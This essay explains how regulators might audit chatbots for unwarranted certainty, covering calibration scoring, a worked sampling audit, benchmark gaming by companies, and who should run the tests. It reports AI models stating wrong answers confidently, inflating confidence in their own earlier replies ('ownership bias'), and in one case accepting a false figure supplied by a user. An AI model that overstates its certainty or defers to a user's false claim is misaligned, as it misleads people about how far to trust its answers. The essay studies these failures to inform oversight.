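Few chatbot answers come with a percentage, so an auditor has to translate phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" into numbers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues built a tool for this in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). They had four chatbots answer 200 factual questions at five levels of certainty and sampled 10,000 of the resulting sentences. Five online workers rated how confident each sentence sounded, from 0 to 100. The researchers then trained a small language model to predict the ratings.

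On sentences that were new to it, the tool's typical error was about seven points, compared with about 14 when the researchers asked GPT-5 for a number. The tool also runs on an ordinary computer at almost no cost, so an auditor could apply it to millions of answers.

The seven-point error overstates the tool's accuracy, though. Before testing the tool, Tao and colleagues discarded ratings that were far from the average for their level of certainty, which left 12,762 of the original 50,000. Some came from careless workers, but others may have come from people who read a phrase differently, and a regulator would want to know about those differences. Only 64 of the 1,622 test sentences came from the high-confidence level, where a rule on false certainty would mostly apply.

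The tool can still show whether a change in wording improves calibration. When Tao and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini hard factual questions with an ordinary prompt, the ECE of its wording was 0.48. When they told it to hedge if uncertain, ECE fell to 0.34 and AUROC rose from 76% to 81%. The same instruction barely helped OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, whose ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.63. GPT-5-mini got only about one in five questions right, so these calibration errors are larger than users would see in everyday use.

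An answer with no hedge is the most important case and the hardest to convert into a probability. "The limit is £25,000" contains no phrase such as "probably" that a regulator could match to a number, although people tend to take it as confident. A regulator could survey the product's users on how often they expect such answers to be right. That would fit American deception law, which requires evidence of what consumers understand. But if people learned to expect less of chatbots, a company could comply without improving its answers.

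Legislators could instead set an accuracy threshold themselves, for example by requiring that 95% of unhedged answers about medicines or tax be correct. The threshold would be a policy decision, like a speed limit, and could be higher for drug doses than for bus times.

### Why an auditor can't simply ask the chatbot

Recent research suggests that if an auditor had a chatbot state its confidence after each answer, the result would depend heavily on how the auditor asked. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It compared the pretrained version of each model with the finished version that follows instructions.

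The later training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Formatting the question as a chat, as consumer products do, brought the total increase to 15.8 points. The effect varied widely. ECE rose from about 6 to 11 points for the largest Llama model and from 6 to 42 for the smallest Gemma.

The researchers then showed the finished models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They presented the answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had written. The models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias".

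These are small or medium-sized models answering exam questions, so the figures don't transfer to ChatGPT or Gemini. But if an auditor relied on a chatbot's own report of its confidence, a trivial change of format could shift the result by 20 points or more, and a company could exploit that. It is safer for the auditor to judge the words that users see.

The experiment also bears on what a company should have known. Overconfidence fell, without any retraining, when the answer was presented as the user's, so a developer has at least one cheap way to better estimate how doubtful an answer is.

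### How often current models guess

Public tests already reveal large differences between products. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs one with 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including health, law and business. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a grading model marks each answer correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

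incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The rate is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In late October, it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

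The calculation leaves out every correct answer, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean 59% of the answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Combining the published figures gives the approximate number of right and wrong answers per 100 questions. The table includes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy on the test.

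| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79 | 12 | 87% |

The last column is more useful than the guessing rate for a rule on certainty. When Fable lacks the answer, it guesses at least as often as Opus, but it gets more questions right, so a user has better reason to believe Fable's answers. All of these percentages would be higher for everyday questions, because the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

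Guessing seems to be partly a design choice, since some leading models guess more than ten times as readily as others. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. The rate can also rise again. GPT-6 Astra scored 50% on the current version of the test, and its successor scored 59%. Caution may reduce the number of correct answers, since Argon answered far fewer questions correctly than Opus, but the published figures don't show how much of that difference is due to caution rather than ignorance.

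The four marks record whether an answer was right, not how sure it sounded. A model that guessed constantly could still be honest about its uncertainty if it introduced each guess with "I'm not certain". Artificial Analysis separately tests how models communicate, but that test ignores whether they are correct. To find unwarranted certainty, an auditor would have to judge both how sure an answer sounded and whether it was right.

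### A worked audit

Suppose a law requires a chatbot to be right in at least 95% of its unhedged answers to factual questions about tax and medicines. An auditor draws questions at random from a large collection of the kind people ask and puts them to the consumer product. Raters who don't know the correct answers mark which replies sound certain, and other people check those replies against official sources. Of the 400 replies that sound certain, 352 (88%) are right.

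Another 400 questions would give a slightly different result, so the auditor calculates a margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.032

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 84.8% to 91.2%. If an auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The upper end of this interval is well below the required 95%, so the company fails.

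If the law required only 90%, the same audit would be inconclusive, because 90% lies inside the interval. At the same accuracy, the auditor would need a little over 1,000 answers to rule out 90%. Results for individual subjects are less precise. If 50 of the 400 answers were about medicines and 44 of those were right, the interval would run from 79% to 97%, and the auditor could not show a breach on medicines alone.

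The law would also have to settle who has the burden of proof, because testing a sample leaves some uncertainty. A company that got 384 of 400 answers right would score 96%, with a confidence interval from about 94% to 98%. With a required score inside that range, the company would pass if the regulator had to prove a breach but fail if the company had to prove compliance.

The calculation assumes that graders mark every answer correctly, and even a small error rate can change the result. If graders mismarked 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a chatbot that was right 95% of the time would appear to be right only 90.5% of the time, and with 400 answers it would fail a test it should pass.

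Automated graders make such errors. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, found that its AI judge agreed with the majority view of human experts in 83.3% of reviewed cases. Those cases concerned how chatbots treat people, which is more subjective than checking a tax limit. Even so, people should recheck every answer that counts against a company (only 48 in this audit) and a sample of those marked right.

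The choice of questions matters as much as the marking. The auditor would need to include some questions with false assumptions, because ordinary ones such as "What is the Isa limit?" might not have revealed ChatGPT's mistake, which was to accept a false figure the user had supplied. Real answers also tend to make several claims, some hedged and some stated flatly, so graders would have to separate the claims before marking them.

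### Hedging everything and training to the test

A company could pass this audit by hedging almost every answer, so the rule also needs a limit on needless doubt, such as a maximum share of correct answers that carry a hedge. A Brier score, where lower is better, can also penalize needless doubt. If an answer has a 95% chance of being right, labelling it "60% sure" gives an expected score of 0.17, compared with 0.0475 for "95% sure".

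Companies could also train their models on the auditor's questions. When Artificial Analysis wrote its current test, it dropped the 600 questions it had published from the earlier one. It publishes some of the new questions and keeps the rest private. At the launch in October 2026, 86 models had almost the same net scores on both sets, with an average difference of 0.2 points. Developers had little chance to train on the public questions before then, so the similar scores don't prove good behaviour, but they provide a baseline. If a company's model later did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, an auditor would have reason to suspect that the company had trained it on them.

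Keeping questions secret won't prevent narrower forms of gaming. A company that knew the audit covered tax and medicines could train its chatbot to be careful about those subjects and leave it overconfident about pensions. An auditor could respond by changing some of the subjects each year without notice.

The auditor also has to test the product people use. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) presents a toolkit for measuring differences in style that standard tests miss. In its example, the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT used more bold type and emojis than the version offered to developers. Results can also vary with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's guessing rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, which makes the model reason for longer. An audit of one setting could therefore misrepresent what most customers receive.

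### Models that change every few weeks

In November 2026 Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Artificial Analysis also noted that OpenAI had replaced GPT-6 Sol in September after seven days. An audit that took three months could easily describe a product that was no longer available.

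Software can put several hundred questions to each new version on the day of its release, but people need longer to check the answers. A regulator could require companies to run an approved test before each release and keep the results, and it could repeat some of the tests itself without warning. It could also judge a company on a year's results across all its versions, which would suit a duty that covers the company's general conduct. But a yearly average could hide a few bad weeks, so the regulator should still look at each version separately.

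### Questions with no agreed answer

A regulator can calculate calibration only for questions with known answers. A chatbot can sound far too sure about the Isa limit, about whether surgery or physiotherapy is better for a particular bad back, and about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, but only the question about the Isa limit has a known answer.

An auditor can score some answers once the outcome is known, for example by recording a chatbot's prediction about mortgage rates in March and checking it in April. For other questions, a panel of experts could say whether informed people disagree, and the auditor could check whether the answer mentions the disagreement. That would extend the audit to many medical questions, but it would revive the objection that officials should not decide which debates are open. Excluding contested questions would avoid this objection but leave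 some of the most persuasive answers unregulated.

### Who would run the audit

The companies have the best data but also the strongest reason to choose easy questions. A private tester is faster and more independent, but still has ties to the industry. Artificial Analysis uses an OpenAI model to mark its factual test, including the answers of OpenAI's own models, and has worked with Google DeepMind to launch another test. A company facing a fine would raise both facts, though neither shows that the results are biased. For some of its other tests, the firm already uses models from three developers as judges to reduce favouritism towards related models, and an official audit could do the same.

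Universities could also do the measuring. ImpactBench, led by researchers at the MIT Media Lab, publishes its scores with the underlying conversations, so outsiders can check how a model got its score. Publishing the conversations would help a company contest a finding, but the questions could not be reused, so the auditor would have to keep writing new ones.

The most defensible arrangement would probably be for the regulator to set the threshold and the subjects, and for an accredited tester with no stake in the outcome to write the questions and run the test. The company could challenge individual marks before any penalty. The regulator would also need the power to demand the company's internal tests, because an outside audit can show that a chatbot was overconfident but not whether the company knew.
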